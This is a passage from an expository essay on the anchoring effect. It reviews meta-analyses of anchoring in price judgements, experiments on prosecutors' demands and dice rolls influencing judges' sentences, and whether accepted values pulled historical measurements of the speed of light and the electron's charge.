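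Identity numbers don't explain the pattern either, since the cards also produced an effect. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that the instructions for the card experiments did not rule out a link between the number and the product's real price. In their small meta-analysis, they therefore classed the cards as "questionable", along with identity numbers. That left four results with clearly random anchors, none of which showed an effect. But three came from Fudenberg and colleagues and the fourth from Ioannidis and colleagues, so the comparison depends on two research teams and a debatable decision about the cards.

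Yoon and colleagues found that one factor mattered: whether the anchors fell among the prices people might actually pay. In their data, 91% of students would pay less than $25 for the chocolates, so most anchors between 0 and 99 were "too much", and raising the anchor had little further effect. Many of the products in Los Angeles were also cheap, with buyers offering an average of $4.73 for chocolates and $3.92 for a class organizer. But unrealistically high anchors can't fully explain the lack of effect there, because the same buyers offered an average of $31.50 for a keyboard, well within the range of the anchors, and their number didn't affect that price either. The Amsterdam anchors, from €0 to €9.90, were also realistic for bottles that cost €6 or €7.50.

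The noise experiment has also had a failed replication. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2013), Maniadis, Tufano and List present new evidence against the robustness of some anchoring results and show why a striking first finding deserves caution. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and each study detects a true effect 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. They get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so a positive result is right only 64% of the time. If an independent replication also succeeds, 64 true positives and about two false ones remain, and the figure rises to 97%. By this reasoning, both the successful and the failed replications of the product experiment count for more than the size of the original effect.

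### Averages over very different experiments

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) combined 53 studies of prices from 24 articles. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated price was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.34) assuming the true effect differs between studies, and 0.29 assuming it is the same in all of them. Squaring 0.27 gives 0.07, so on average the anchor accounted for about 7% of the variation in people's prices. This effect is weaker than the early studies suggested, but clearly above zero.

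Results vary widely around this average. Li and colleagues report an I² of 88%, meaning that 88% of the variation between the studies' results is beyond what chance differences between samples would produce. From their estimate of this variation, we calculate that the true correlation would lie between about −0.2 and 0.7 in most studies of this kind. A new price experiment could therefore find a strong effect or none without contradicting the average.

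| Kind of study | Average correlation | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly random anchor | 0.21 | 23 |
| Fixed anchor with no explanation | 0.28 | 20 |
| Anchor with some relevance to the product | 0.42 | 10 |
| Buying | 0.27 | 36 |
| Selling | 0.25 | 17 |
| No real payment | 0.31 | 31 |
| Real payment for some participants | 0.24 | 14 |
| Real payment for every participant | 0.16 | 8 |

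Relevant anchors had about twice the effect of random ones, and this difference remained when Li and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. With these controls, the apparent effect of payment did not remain, and anchors had a somewhat smaller effect in selling tasks, though this last difference was not always statistically significant.

Publication bias may have raised the average, because small studies with small effects seem to be missing from the literature. A formal test for this pattern was not significant (p = 0.40), so Li and colleagues tentatively conclude that the bias is not serious.

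Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers the whole field, not only prices. Of its 2,601 effects, 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one, and these average g = 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). That average corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, so anchoring appears weaker for prices than for judgements in general, although the conversion is rough.

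Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the average effect remained large after they corrected for it. Their I² was 94%, even higher than for prices. The narrow confidence interval means they estimated the average precisely, but the effects in many experiments may still be far from it.

The effect was smaller, or absent, in several conditions:

- The anchor was a random number.
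- The anchor was incidental, meaning that it was present but nobody had to compare it with anything.
- The anchor came from a different dimension, such as a height before a question about width.
- Participants could earn money for good answers.
- Participants used a technique for reducing the bias.

The effect also depended on whether people learned which side of the anchor the answer was on, as Simmons and colleagues had found. An earlier version of the paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, adds that people who knew more about the subject were less affected.

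The experiments compared here differ in many other ways, so Schley and Weingarten also varied some of the conditions in a new preregistered study. Knowledge, a change of dimension and the techniques for reducing bias again made a difference, but payment did not. The earlier studies that paid participants may have had smaller effects for some other reason, such as a stricter design.

### Numbers that are merely present

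Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) argued in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* that a number, such as a house number or a page number, can influence a judgement even when people do not have to consider it as an answer. They called this basic anchoring.

In Wilson and colleagues' first study, 116 students drew a slip of paper from a bag. In the anchor groups, every slip had the number 1,930 on it. Some of these students compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others with the number of physicians and surgeons in the local phone book. Everyone then estimated the number of countries. Overall, students who had drawn 1,930 gave higher estimates than students whose slip had no number. After five studies, Wilson and colleagues concluded that a number can affect people's estimates even if they don't compare it with the quantity they are judging, as long as they pay enough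 attention to the number.

Another of their experiments supports the condition about attention. People who copied out numbers five times showed more anchoring than people who copied them once, and copying them once had no effect. Even with this condition, the claim may be too strong, since Brewer and Chapman found in 2002 that basic anchoring was fragile.

Researchers later claimed that even numbers people had hardly any reason to notice could influence their judgements. Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that numbers in the surroundings could act as anchors, but a replication of one of their studies with a much larger sample found no effect. Other researchers asked people what they would pay for a meal at a restaurant called either Studio 17 or Studio 97. Li and colleagues included that work in a group of six studies whose anchors were in a different unit or dimension from the answer.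 The group's average correlation was 0.14, and the confidence interval just included zero.

The blog Replication Index recommends checking results like these with replications that researchers publish whatever the outcome, and with meta-analyses that correct for publication bias. For incidental anchors, the large replication found no effect, and Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis found reduced or no effects. There is little reason to expect a number on a restaurant's sign to change what people pay for dinner.

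### A question as a hint

Outside experiments, people seldom ask whether something is more or less than a number they picked at random. If a guide asks a visitor, "Do you think this bridge is more or less than 300 years old?", the visitor can reasonably infer that its age is not far from 300 and adjust their guess towards that number. On this view, participants in anchoring experiments treat the experimenter's number as a hint, and their only mistake is to trust an experimenter who chose it to mislead them.

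Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence with what one already believes, gives the size of the adjustment. Suppose that a person's own uncertainty and the likely error of the hint both follow bell curves. The best estimate is then the weighted average of anchor and own estimate, with this weight on the anchor:

w = (own uncertainty)² ÷ [(own uncertainty)² + (likely error of the hint)²]

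Take three people who would all guess 800 miles for the Mississippi, and who are asked whether it is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles. The uncertainties are invented standard deviations:

| Person | Own uncertainty | Likely error of the hint | Weight on the anchor | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows little | 600 miles | 600 miles | 0.5 | 1,400 miles |
| Knows more | 200 miles | 600 miles | 0.1 | 920 miles |
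| Knows little, but thinks the number is random | 600 miles | Unlimited | 0 | 800 miles |

The person who knows little should move by 600 miles and the person who knows more by only 120. This agrees with the finding that knowledge reduces anchoring, and it explains why relevant anchors affect prices more than random ones. But other theories also predict the effect of knowledge, including the idea that people stop at the first plausible answer.

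Under the formula, people would have to think the experimenter's number was about 3.6 times as accurate as their own guess to justify an anchoring index of 0.93, which Jacowitz and Kahneman found for the population of Chicago. That is a lot of confidence to place in a number when the question only asks whether the answer is higher or lower, so some of the movement toward it may be reasonable, but probably not all of it.

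If this account were right, a number that people know to be random would have no effect, yet people were influenced by Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune and by the slip of paper drawn from a bag. Wilson and colleagues found that such numbers had less influence on people who knew more, but if people had recognised the numbers as worthless, even those who knew less would not have been influenced.

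Ariely and colleagues tested the account in another way, by giving 44 students three anchors in turn. Each came with a different but similarly unpleasant noise, and after each one the students stated the lowest payment they would accept:

| Order of anchors | First price | Second price | Third price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, then 90 cents | 33.5 cents | 43.5 cents | 45.3 cents |
| 90, 50, then 10 cents | 72.8 cents | 63.2 cents | 63.1 cents |

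By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three numbers, yet those who had started with 90 cents still asked for more money. If they had been treating the numbers as information, the order should not have mattered. This shows that the first anchor had a lasting effect, but not why. A student might have taken 90 cents as a hint about the going rate, set a price accordingly, and then tried to stay consistent with it.

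Chapman and Johnson (1999) asked people whether they thought the number was informative. In one experiment with social security numbers, 34% said it was, and in another 15% did. These people showed more anchoring than the others in the second experiment, as the account predicts, but not in the first. In one of their experiments, 57% also thought the experimenter wanted the number to influence them. Some may have gone along with this, although doing so is less attractive when the answer can cost them money.

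Those percentages are too small to explain the effect on prices. In the studies that Yoon and colleagues pooled, each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average price by about 23 cents. If only 34% of people had responded to the number, they would have had to raise their prices by 68 cents for each dollar. If only 15% had responded, the increase would have had to be more than $1.50, which is larger than the change in the anchor. The calculation assumes that people in the price experiments were about as trusting as Chapman and Johnson's participants, and that they could report what they believed, though people might treat a number as a hint without realising it.

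A more direct test is to change what people know about where the number came from. Ioannidis (2023), in *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness*, did this online by giving participants more or less information about how he had determined the anchor. He expected a fuller explanation to weaken the effect, because participants would have less reason to think the number was informative. Instead, the effect was stronger with more information, possibly because a longer explanation makes people pay more attention to the number. Wilson and colleagues had found that basic anchoring requires such attention.

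## Prison sentences: anchors and professional judges

Judges have training that the students who priced wine and chocolates lacked, and their decisions can send someone to prison for years. At the end of a German criminal trial, the prosecutor asks for a particular sentence and the defence then recommends its own, so the judge hears both numbers before deciding. In 2001, the psychologists Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler published three studies of how such demands affect sentences when the facts of the case stay the same.

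### One case file, two demands

InThinking's study guide *Englich and Mussweiler (2001)* describes the procedure of their first study. Nineteen young trial judges, with nine months' experience on average, read a file about an alleged rape and the relevant law for about 15 minutes and formed an opinion. They then learned that the prosecutor demanded a sentence of either 2 or 34 months, said whether this was too low, adequate or too high, and gave their own sentence. The average sentence was 18.78 months after the low demand and 28.70 after the high one, so the anchoring index is (28.70 − 18.78) ÷ (34 − 2), or 0.31.

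The demand influenced these judges even though it came last. They had already read the evidence and formed an opinion, but they may have started again from the demand when they had to assess it.

The study had no control group to show which demand affected the sentences. When 24 law students judged the case in a pretest, their average was 17.21 months. That is close to the judges' average after the low demand, which suggests that the high demand caused most of the effect. But the comparison is uncertain because judges may be harsher than students.

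In another study, Englich and Mussweiler recruited judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience. A computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 12 or 34 months. According to the handbook chapter *Anchoring effect*, the high demand led to sentences almost 8 months longer, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.35. The computer science student's demands influenced law students to a similar degree.

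Only 16 experienced judges took part in this study, according to *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis of legal experiments by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021). Their confidence interval for the study's effect includes zero, so the study is weak evidence on its own.

### A journalist, a heckler and a pair of dice

A judge may properly consider a prosecutor's demand, because the prosecutor knows the file and the law and has probably seen similar cases. The formula for combining a hint with one's own estimate gives the demand some weight, though less than it would give a neutral expert's opinion. A computer science student's demand deserves very little weight, and a dice roll deserves none.

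Englich, Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested numbers of this last kind in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, gives more detail about the experiments:

- **A journalist's question.** A journalist asked legal professionals whether the sentence in the rape case would be higher or lower than one year, or than three years. Sentences were 32% longer after the higher number, according to The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*. If the shorter sentences averaged about two years, the index would be about 0.3.
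- **A random demand.** Judges and prosecutors with 13 years' experience on average read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They saw a prosecutor's demand of three or nine months on probation, with a clear statement that the number was random. The high number led to longer sentences (d = 0.71).
- **Loaded dice.** Junior lawyers judged the same theft, but rolled dice to set the prosecutor's demand and wrote it on their own questionnaires. The experimenters had loaded the dice so that the total was always three or nine.

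The dice produced average sentences of about 5 and 8 months, according to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, which mislabels them as years. The two anchors were six months apart, so the index is about 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. This is higher than the index for the real prosecutor's demand, but it doesn't show that dice influence judges more than prosecutors do, because the crime was different and the dice anchors were so close together. By standardised effect size, the dice had the smaller effect.

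79% of the junior lawyers said the dice result was not relevant to their decision. At least some of them must have been influenced by it anyway, because the other 21% could not have produced the average difference of 3 months by themselves. They would have had to change their sentences by about 14 months, but all the sentences in the experiment were between 1 and 12 months.

These experiments had 42, 39 and 52 participants, who all had to compare the number with the right sentence before giving their own. No court requires this comparison, and the effect may depend heavily on it. In a 2005 study by Englich, a spectator in court shouted either "Give him five years!" or "Set him free!" Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, report that the effect could disappear when participants didn't have to assess the number. Bystranowski and colleagues list two effect sizes for Englich's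 study, 0.92 and 0.16, which are consistent with that. Across all legal experiments, though, they found no reliable difference between studies with and without a comparative question.

### Two averages for two comparisons

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 effects from 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals. Most of the research concerns damages in civil cases, where the anchor is often the amount a plaintiff asks for.

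In studies with a control group, people who saw an anchor differed from people who saw none by an average of d = 0.58. In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, the average difference was d = 0.91.

The difference between a high-anchor group and a low-anchor group combines the shifts from both anchors. If those shifts were always equal in size, this difference would be twice the difference between either group and a control group.

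Bystranowski and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap. People without an anchor may supply their own, which makes their answers vary more and lowers d. That may be true, but the arithmetic would produce a gap even without this effect.

| | Anchor compared with none | High compared with low |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| After correction for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
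| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant anchor | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Number from one side in the case | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant anchor | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The correction assumes that small studies with weak results are missing, and adds 14 such studies for each kind of comparison. It is approximate, but it removes almost a third of the effect. Even the uncorrected figures may be slightly high. The high–low studies have an average correlation of 0.38, or a d of about 0.8. For the 19 young judges, the averages and spreads in the study guide give a d of about 1.25, but the meta-analysis lists 1.58.

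Professionals showed somewhat smaller effects than laypeople in both columns, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison counts law students as professionals, and few studies tested both groups on the same case.

The evidence on relevance is just as thin, since the high–low figure for relevant anchors rests on only two effects. A direct test by Glöckner and Englich (2015) is more informative, but accounts of its results conflict. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite it as showing that clearly irrelevant anchors had no effect, whereas Bystranowski and colleagues calculate an effect of 0.74 for irrelevant anchors and about twice that, 1.49, for relevant ones.

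### What an expert knows

Someone who knows the length of the Mississippi doesn't need an anchor, but a judge can know the law and the file thoroughly and still not know how many months are right, because there is no correct sentence to look up. In Englich's materials, experienced judges who read the same theft file chose anything from acquittal to 15 months, and for the rape case they chose anything from acquittal to five and a half years.

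Uhl and Pickett found similar disagreement and called sentencing "closer to roulette than to justice". According to the University of Cambridge's description of their work, some judges would drop a case of theft or impose a trivial fine, while others would send the same thief to prison for four months.

If people stop adjusting from an anchor at the edge of the range they find plausible, expertise should reduce anchoring only as far as it narrows that range. For prison sentences, expertise may not narrow the range much. According to a theory of punitive damages by Kahneman and colleagues (1998), people agree fairly well on how outrageous an act was and how severely to punish it, but they have no fixed way to turn severity into dollars. Judges may likewise learn from experience how to rank crimes, but not how many months each deserves.

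In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) report experiments with more than 600 trial judges in three countries, with results that fit this account. Judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to answer in months rather than years. Their sentences also depended on the order in which they saw criminal cases. Scale distortion could explain why the unit matters, but so could rounding. A judge who has 8 months in mind may round it up to one year when answering in years.

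Estate agents face a similar problem, since a house has no exact value until somebody buys it. In Northcraft and Neale's 1987 experiment, the listing price of a house influenced even estate agents who had a ten-page booklet of the information they normally use.

A listing price is reasonable to consider, because the seller usually has some idea of what the house is worth. But most of the agents denied using it. An expert who doesn't notice the listing price's influence has no reason to ask whether the price is too high and correct for it.

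Englich reports that the demands influenced experienced judges and junior lawyers equally, but the judges were much more certain of their sentences. Experience may therefore make the problem worse, because a judge who feels certain is less likely to look for a reason to reconsider.

### When the defence speaks too

In most of these experiments, participants saw only one number, whereas real judges usually hear from both sides. Englich argued that speaking first gives the prosecution an advantage, partly because its demand influences the defence lawyer. In *The last word in court* (2005), she and her colleagues found that defence recommendations moved towards the prosecution's demand, and that this shift explained part of the demand's effect on the judge. Englich therefore suggested that defendants might do better if the defence spoke first.

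Imhoff and Nickolaus tested the order of speaking in a preregistered experiment with 475 law students, far more people than in any of Englich's studies. The students read a detailed file about a man who had killed another by hitting him with a bottle, including both sides' closing arguments. They did not have to say whether either demand was too high or too low. All figures are in months:

| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
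|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Raising the prosecution's demand by 48 months added about 14 months to the sentence, an anchoring index of roughly 0.3. Lowering the defence's demand by the same amount shortened the sentence by about 17 or 18 months, an index of 0.35 to 0.38. The order of the demands made no detectable difference.

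This result differs from that of the 2025 experiments on conflicting anchors, in which the first number had more influence. The law students could look back at either demand while deciding, which may have removed any advantage of coming first. Imhoff and Nickolaus defend this design by arguing that German judges take notes and have both demands in front of them.

The experiment does not test the other half of Englich's argument, that the prosecution's demand influences the defence's, because the defence's demand was already printed in the booklet. In a real trial, a defence lawyer who hears a high demand might ask for six months more than they otherwise would. At the rate Imhoff and Nickolaus measured, that would add about two months to the sentence. The defence could prevent this by speaking first, even if the order makes no difference to the judge.

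The sentences also varied more when the two demands were further apart. Their standard deviation was 14 to 21 months when the demands differed by 30 months, and 28 to 31 months when they differed by 126. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence, rather than averaging the two. But the sentences would also vary more if every student averaged the demands and the students differed only in how much weight they gave each side.

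Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that a prosecutor's or defence lawyer's demand is also legitimate information. Their experiment shows that demands affect sentences when the case file is detailed and there is no comparative question, but it can't show that following the demands is a mistake. The dice experiment can show this, but it is much smaller.

### From written cases to real courts

Every experiment described here used an invented case. People may read such a file less carefully than a judge reads a real one, and a number stands out more in a few pages than in a long trial. If brevity were the main cause of the anchoring effect, the effect should shrink as the materials become more realistic. Bystranowski and colleagues found only slightly smaller effects with written cases of more than 1,000 words than with shorter ones, and recordings of mock trials did not consistently weaken the effect.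 But none of these materials gave participants the responsibility of sentencing a real person.

Records from real courts have the opposite weakness. Englich cites two analyses of court files in which sentences closely followed the prosecution's requests, and a study in which bail decisions depended on whether the prosecution opposed bail. But prosecutors ask for longer sentences when the crime is worse, so requests and sentences would rise together even if judges ignored the requests. A more convincing study would use courts that assign cases to prosecutors at random, and test whether defendants assigned a stricter prosecutor receive longer sentences.

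### Ranges, caps and averages

Legal limits on sentences restrict how far an anchor can move them. If the law had allowed only 5 to 7 months for the supermarket theft, the dice could not have moved anyone's sentence by more than two months. But wide limits offer little protection. Participants in Englich's experiments had the relevant passages of the penal code in front of them, and the anchors still affected their sentences. German law allows from 1 to 15 years for manslaughter, depending on the circumstances, a range easily wide enough for the effect that Imhoff and Nickolaus measured.

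The limit can also become an anchor. Rachlinski and colleagues found that judges awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal cap on damages. Bystranowski and colleagues put the effect at d = 0.95 among 58 American judges and 0.46 among 112 Canadian ones. A cap meant to hold awards down may therefore raise those that would have been well below it.

Bystranowski and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers a useful anchor instead, such as the average award in similar cases. An average could also work for sentences and would probably make judges more consistent, but if the earlier sentences were too long, the average would be too. Judges could also list reasons against a demand before deciding, as the car experts did with the owner's price, but a judge who did this only for the prosecution's demand would favour the defence.

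## The speed of light, the electron's charge and the gravitational constant: measuring towards an accepted value

Unlike a judge's sentence for theft, an old measurement of the speed of light can be checked against a known value. Between 1935 and 1941, several experiments agreed on a value about 17 kilometres per second too low. In *Escape from Zanzibar*, Isaac calls this a bandwagon effect, meaning that experiments from the same period tend to agree with one another.

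The accepted value of a constant may act as an anchor, but not quite in the way a number spun on a wheel does, because physicists calculate the speed of light from readings instead of guessing it. The accepted value can therefore affect their result only through their decisions, such as which readings to discard and when to stop looking for faults.

### Seventeen kilometres per second

In 1929, Albert Michelson began a new measurement of the speed of light near Laguna Beach, California. His equipment sent light from a spinning mirror to a fixed mirror and back. By the time the light returned, the spinning mirror had turned slightly, so the beam came back to a different place. The size of that shift gave the speed. Michelson died early in the project, but his collaborators Pease and Pearson took almost 3,000 readings over two years and published the result in 1935.

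The table shows the main values Isaac lists. The uncertainties are roughly standard deviations, so the true value should lie within the stated range about two thirds of the time. The last column shows the difference from the present value, 299,792.458 km/s.

| Year | Source | Speed of light (km/s) | Difference (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 | −18.5 |
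| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 | −16.5 |
| 1942 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 ± 4 | −16.5 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 | +0.5 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 ± 2 | +3.5 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | +0.2 |

Anderson and Hüttel sent flickering light along two paths of different lengths and measured electronically how far one flicker lagged behind the other, instead of using a spinning mirror. Agreement between such different methods made the value look secure. In 1942, Raymond Birge reviewed the measurements and recommended 299,776 ± 4. He had suggested the same value and uncertainty in 1934, based partly on early results from Laguna Beach.

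During the Second World War, Birge's value caused distance errors in Oboe, a British system that located bombers by timing radar signals between the aircraft and two ground stations. Using 299,787.6 km/s instead removed most of the errors. Carl Aslakson later found a similar mismatch between distances measured with the American system Shoran and distances surveyed on the ground. He checked his equipment and calculations first, and questioned the speed of light only as a last resort. Working backwards from the distances, he got 299,792.4 km/s.

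### Errors that averaging can't remove

A random error differs from one reading to the next, so it shrinks when people average many readings. If the readings are independent:

random error of the average = spread of the readings ÷ √(number of readings)

A systematic error shifts every reading in the same direction. Someone who measures a room with a stretched tape gets too short a length every time, and repeating the measurement doesn't correct the error.

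The readings from Laguna Beach had a standard deviation of 13.3 km/s. If all 3,000 were independent, the random error of their average was 13.3 ÷ √3,000, or about 0.24 km/s. The published value was 18.5 km/s too low, so nearly all of that difference must have been systematic error.

Physicists can calculate random error from the readings alone. To find a systematic error, they have to think of a possible cause, such as a change in temperature, and work out how much it affects the result. They can't calculate how many causes they have missed, so at some point they have to decide that they have looked hard enough.

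### Stopping at the accepted value

Looking back in 1957, Birge argued that the accepted value influences when an investigator stops looking for faults. At first, a precise experiment usually has many faults that give results far from the accepted value. The investigator looks for these faults and corrects them until the result is close to that value, and then, Birge wrote, "he stops!"

Suppose that the true speed is 299,792 km/s, the accepted value is 299,776, and the equipment has three faults that each make the result too low (the faults are invented):

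| Faults corrected | Result (km/s) | Difference from the accepted value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 299,735 | −41 |
| One | 299,758 | −18 |
| Two | 299,775 | −1 |
| All three | 299,792 | +16 |

The investigator stops after correcting two faults, because the result now looks right. Both corrections were sound, and nobody invented any data. An investigator whose faults make the result too high reaches 299,792 km/s, still sees a difference of 16 km/s from the accepted value, and keeps looking for something to correct. Results from both directions would therefore cluster around the accepted value.

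Birge's investigator starts away from the anchor and stops on reaching it. This differs from the insufficient adjustment described for the freezing point of vodka, in which people start at the anchor and stop too soon.

### Was the 1935 uncertainty simply too small?

A more ordinary explanation for the 1935 result is that its ±6 km/s uncertainty was too small. The original publication reported an average deviation of 11 km/s. The ±6 came from Birge, who based it only on a narrow cluster of readings he considered good and excluded a wide scatter he considered bad. The present value is 3.1 standard deviations from the 1935 result with that uncertainty, but using the full spread of ±13.3 reduces the gap to about 1.4, which is not unusual.

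The larger figure is no better justified in principle, because the spread of the readings doesn't measure a fault they all share. But it shows that the 1935 result is surprising only if we accept Birge's treatment of the data.

But a larger uncertainty makes the agreement between the experiments harder to explain. The four measurements from 1935 to 1941 lie within 5 km/s of one another. If their errors were independent, with standard deviations of 13.3, 15, 10 and 14 km/s, the measurements would agree this closely only about 1% of the time. Birge similarly noted that eight results, obtained by six investigators using four methods, agreed about twice as well as their stated uncertainties implied.

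The four measurements were not fully independent. Anderson made two of them, and he and Hüttel used the same type of electronic light detector, so a common fault could have affected three of the four. Some of the agreement also came from a later correction. Anderson first published 299,764 and Hüttel 299,768, and both values rose to 299,771 after a correction, recommended by Birge, for how light pulses travel through air. The chance of such close agreement is about 1% with the corrected values and nearly 8% with the values as first published. An investigator working towards 299,774 is unlikely to have stopped at 299,764, unless he was satisfied with a gap smaller than his own uncertainty.

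So the 1935 uncertainty was too small, which is enough to explain why the result was so far off. The agreement is only weak evidence for Birge's explanation without laboratory notebooks showing when each investigator stopped searching. To calculate an anchoring index, psychologists give one group a low anchor and another a high one. Nobody can calculate one for the physicists of the 1930s, because they all had roughly the same accepted value.

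Birge's own recommendation is the better candidate for an anchored judgement. He gave the same figure twice in eight years, and his stated uncertainty of ±4 was smaller than that of any measurement he based it on. Combining results reduces the uncertainty from independent errors, but not from an error the results share. The present value is four standard deviations from his.

### Did the electron's charge creep upwards?

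The best-known story of this kind concerns the charge of the electron. The physicist Richard Feynman said that measurements made after Robert Millikan's were each a little higher than the last, until they settled at the right value. He thought physicists had looked hard for mistakes when their result was well above Millikan's, and less hard when it was close. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) points out that Feynman gave no source for this, and collects the published values.

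Millikan watched tiny charged drops of oil fall through air and then rise in an electric field. A drop's falling speed depends on its size and on the viscosity of the air, which is how strongly the air resists movement. Millikan used the viscosity to work out the size of each drop, and again to work out the force on it. As a result:

calculated charge = constant × (viscosity of air)^1.5

Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, put the error in Millikan's value for the electron's charge at 0.6%, or three standard deviations, and blame a faulty viscosity figure. If the viscosity figure is 0.4% too low, the charge comes out 0.6% too low. Measuring more drops can't correct this, because the same figure goes into the calculation for each one.

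In a second method, physicists used X-rays instead of oil drops. They measured the spacing of atoms in a crystal and from that calculated the number of atoms in a gram. They already knew how much electric charge it takes to deposit a gram of silver from a solution, at one electron per atom, so they could divide that charge by the number of atoms to get the charge of one electron.

These are the values SciPython lists up to 1937, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The present value is 1.60218.

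| Year | Source | Method | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 |
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0032 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
| 1929 | Birge | Review | 1.5911 ± 0.0016 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.6028 ± 0.0008 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
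| 1935 | Söderman | X-rays | 1.6030 ± 0.0010 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops, with a new viscosity | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 |
| 1936 and 1937 | Birge | Review | 1.6021 ± 0.0002 |
| 1937 | von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 1.5998 ± 0.0017 |
| 1937 | Robinson | Review | 1.6021 ± 0.0003 |

The values do not rise gradually. The X-ray results from 1931 to 1935 are all within one standard deviation of the present value, and the highest of them came first. In 1936, one oil-drop value was above the present value and another was even lower than Millikan's.

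The early X-ray results are the best support for Feynman's story. They rose from 1.5924 in 1928 to 1.5988 in 1929 and 1.6031 in 1931. Wadlund's 1928 value is almost identical to Millikan's and more than four standard deviations below the present one, so he may have stopped looking for errors when he matched Millikan. But there are only three results, and Bäcklin's uncertainty in 1929 was wide enough to include the present value. The list also covers only the papers that SciPython could obtain and has none between 1917 and 1928, so it can't rule out a slow rise in those years.

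Physicists at the time saw two competing values for the electron's charge. According to a 1935 review that DavePhD quotes in a Skeptics Stack Exchange answer, physicists generally accepted Millikan's value in 1929 to within one part in 1,000, but by 1935 the oil-drop and X-ray values differed by more than seven parts in 1,000. If researchers using X-rays had kept their results close to Millikan's, this gap would not have opened.

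Isaac counts the acceptance of the X-ray value as another case of better precision ending a bandwagon. That seems right for the values physicists accepted, but less so for the values they measured. Birge was again the reviewer. His 1929 value was close to Millikan's, with about half of Millikan's uncertainty, and it is seven standard deviations below the present value. By 1936 he had moved to 1.6021. If Millikan's result anchored him, it did not do so for long once he had several X-ray measurements.

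### How often new results surprise

The uncertainties that physicists attach to constants are often too small. Henrion and Fischhoff measured this in their original 1986 study, by comparing old values of physical constants with newer and more precise ones. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, describe the measure, which Henrion and Fischhoff named the surprise index:

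surprise index = share of new results more than 2.3 old standard deviations from the old result

If the old uncertainties had been right and followed a bell curve, about 2% of new results would have fallen that far away. The actual share was about 10% to 40%.

By this standard, Bergstrand's 1950 value for the speed of light was surprising compared with Birge's recommended value, which was 16.7 km/s lower and had an uncertainty of 4 km/s, a ratio of 4.2. It was not surprising compared with Anderson's 1937 value, which was 21.7 km/s lower but had an uncertainty of 15 km/s, a ratio of 1.4. Anderson's value was further from the truth than Birge's, but his uncertainty was more realistic.

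The expected 2% assumes that the new result has almost no error. If a new measurement is only as precise as the old one, about 10% of new results should be surprises even when both uncertainties are right. Henrion and Fischhoff compared old values with more precise ones, so error in the new values can't explain much of their result, and it is far too small to explain 40%.

People make a similar mistake when they state ranges from memory. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when experts and laypeople give ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, the ranges typically miss it 20% to 45% of the time. Physicists did only a little better with instruments and repeated readings. W. J. Youden gave one reason in *Systematic errors in physical constants*. Laboratories often based their uncertainty on repeated readings under carefully controlled conditions, but such readings reveal little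 about faults in the method. When two laboratories measured the same constant, their results nearly always differed by many times the stated error.

Overconfidence of this kind needs no anchor, and it affects results differently. Understated uncertainties make results disagree more than they should, whereas stopping at an accepted value makes them agree too closely until a better method shifts them all at once. Henrion and Fischhoff mention a case that appears to fit the second pattern, involving a measure of a slight difference in behaviour between matter and antimatter. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differ from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody has found anything in the experiments to explain the discrepancy.

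### The constant that will not settle

If accepted values always attracted new measurements, physicists would by now agree on the gravitational constant, G, which sets the strength of gravity. Newton's law gives the force between two masses:

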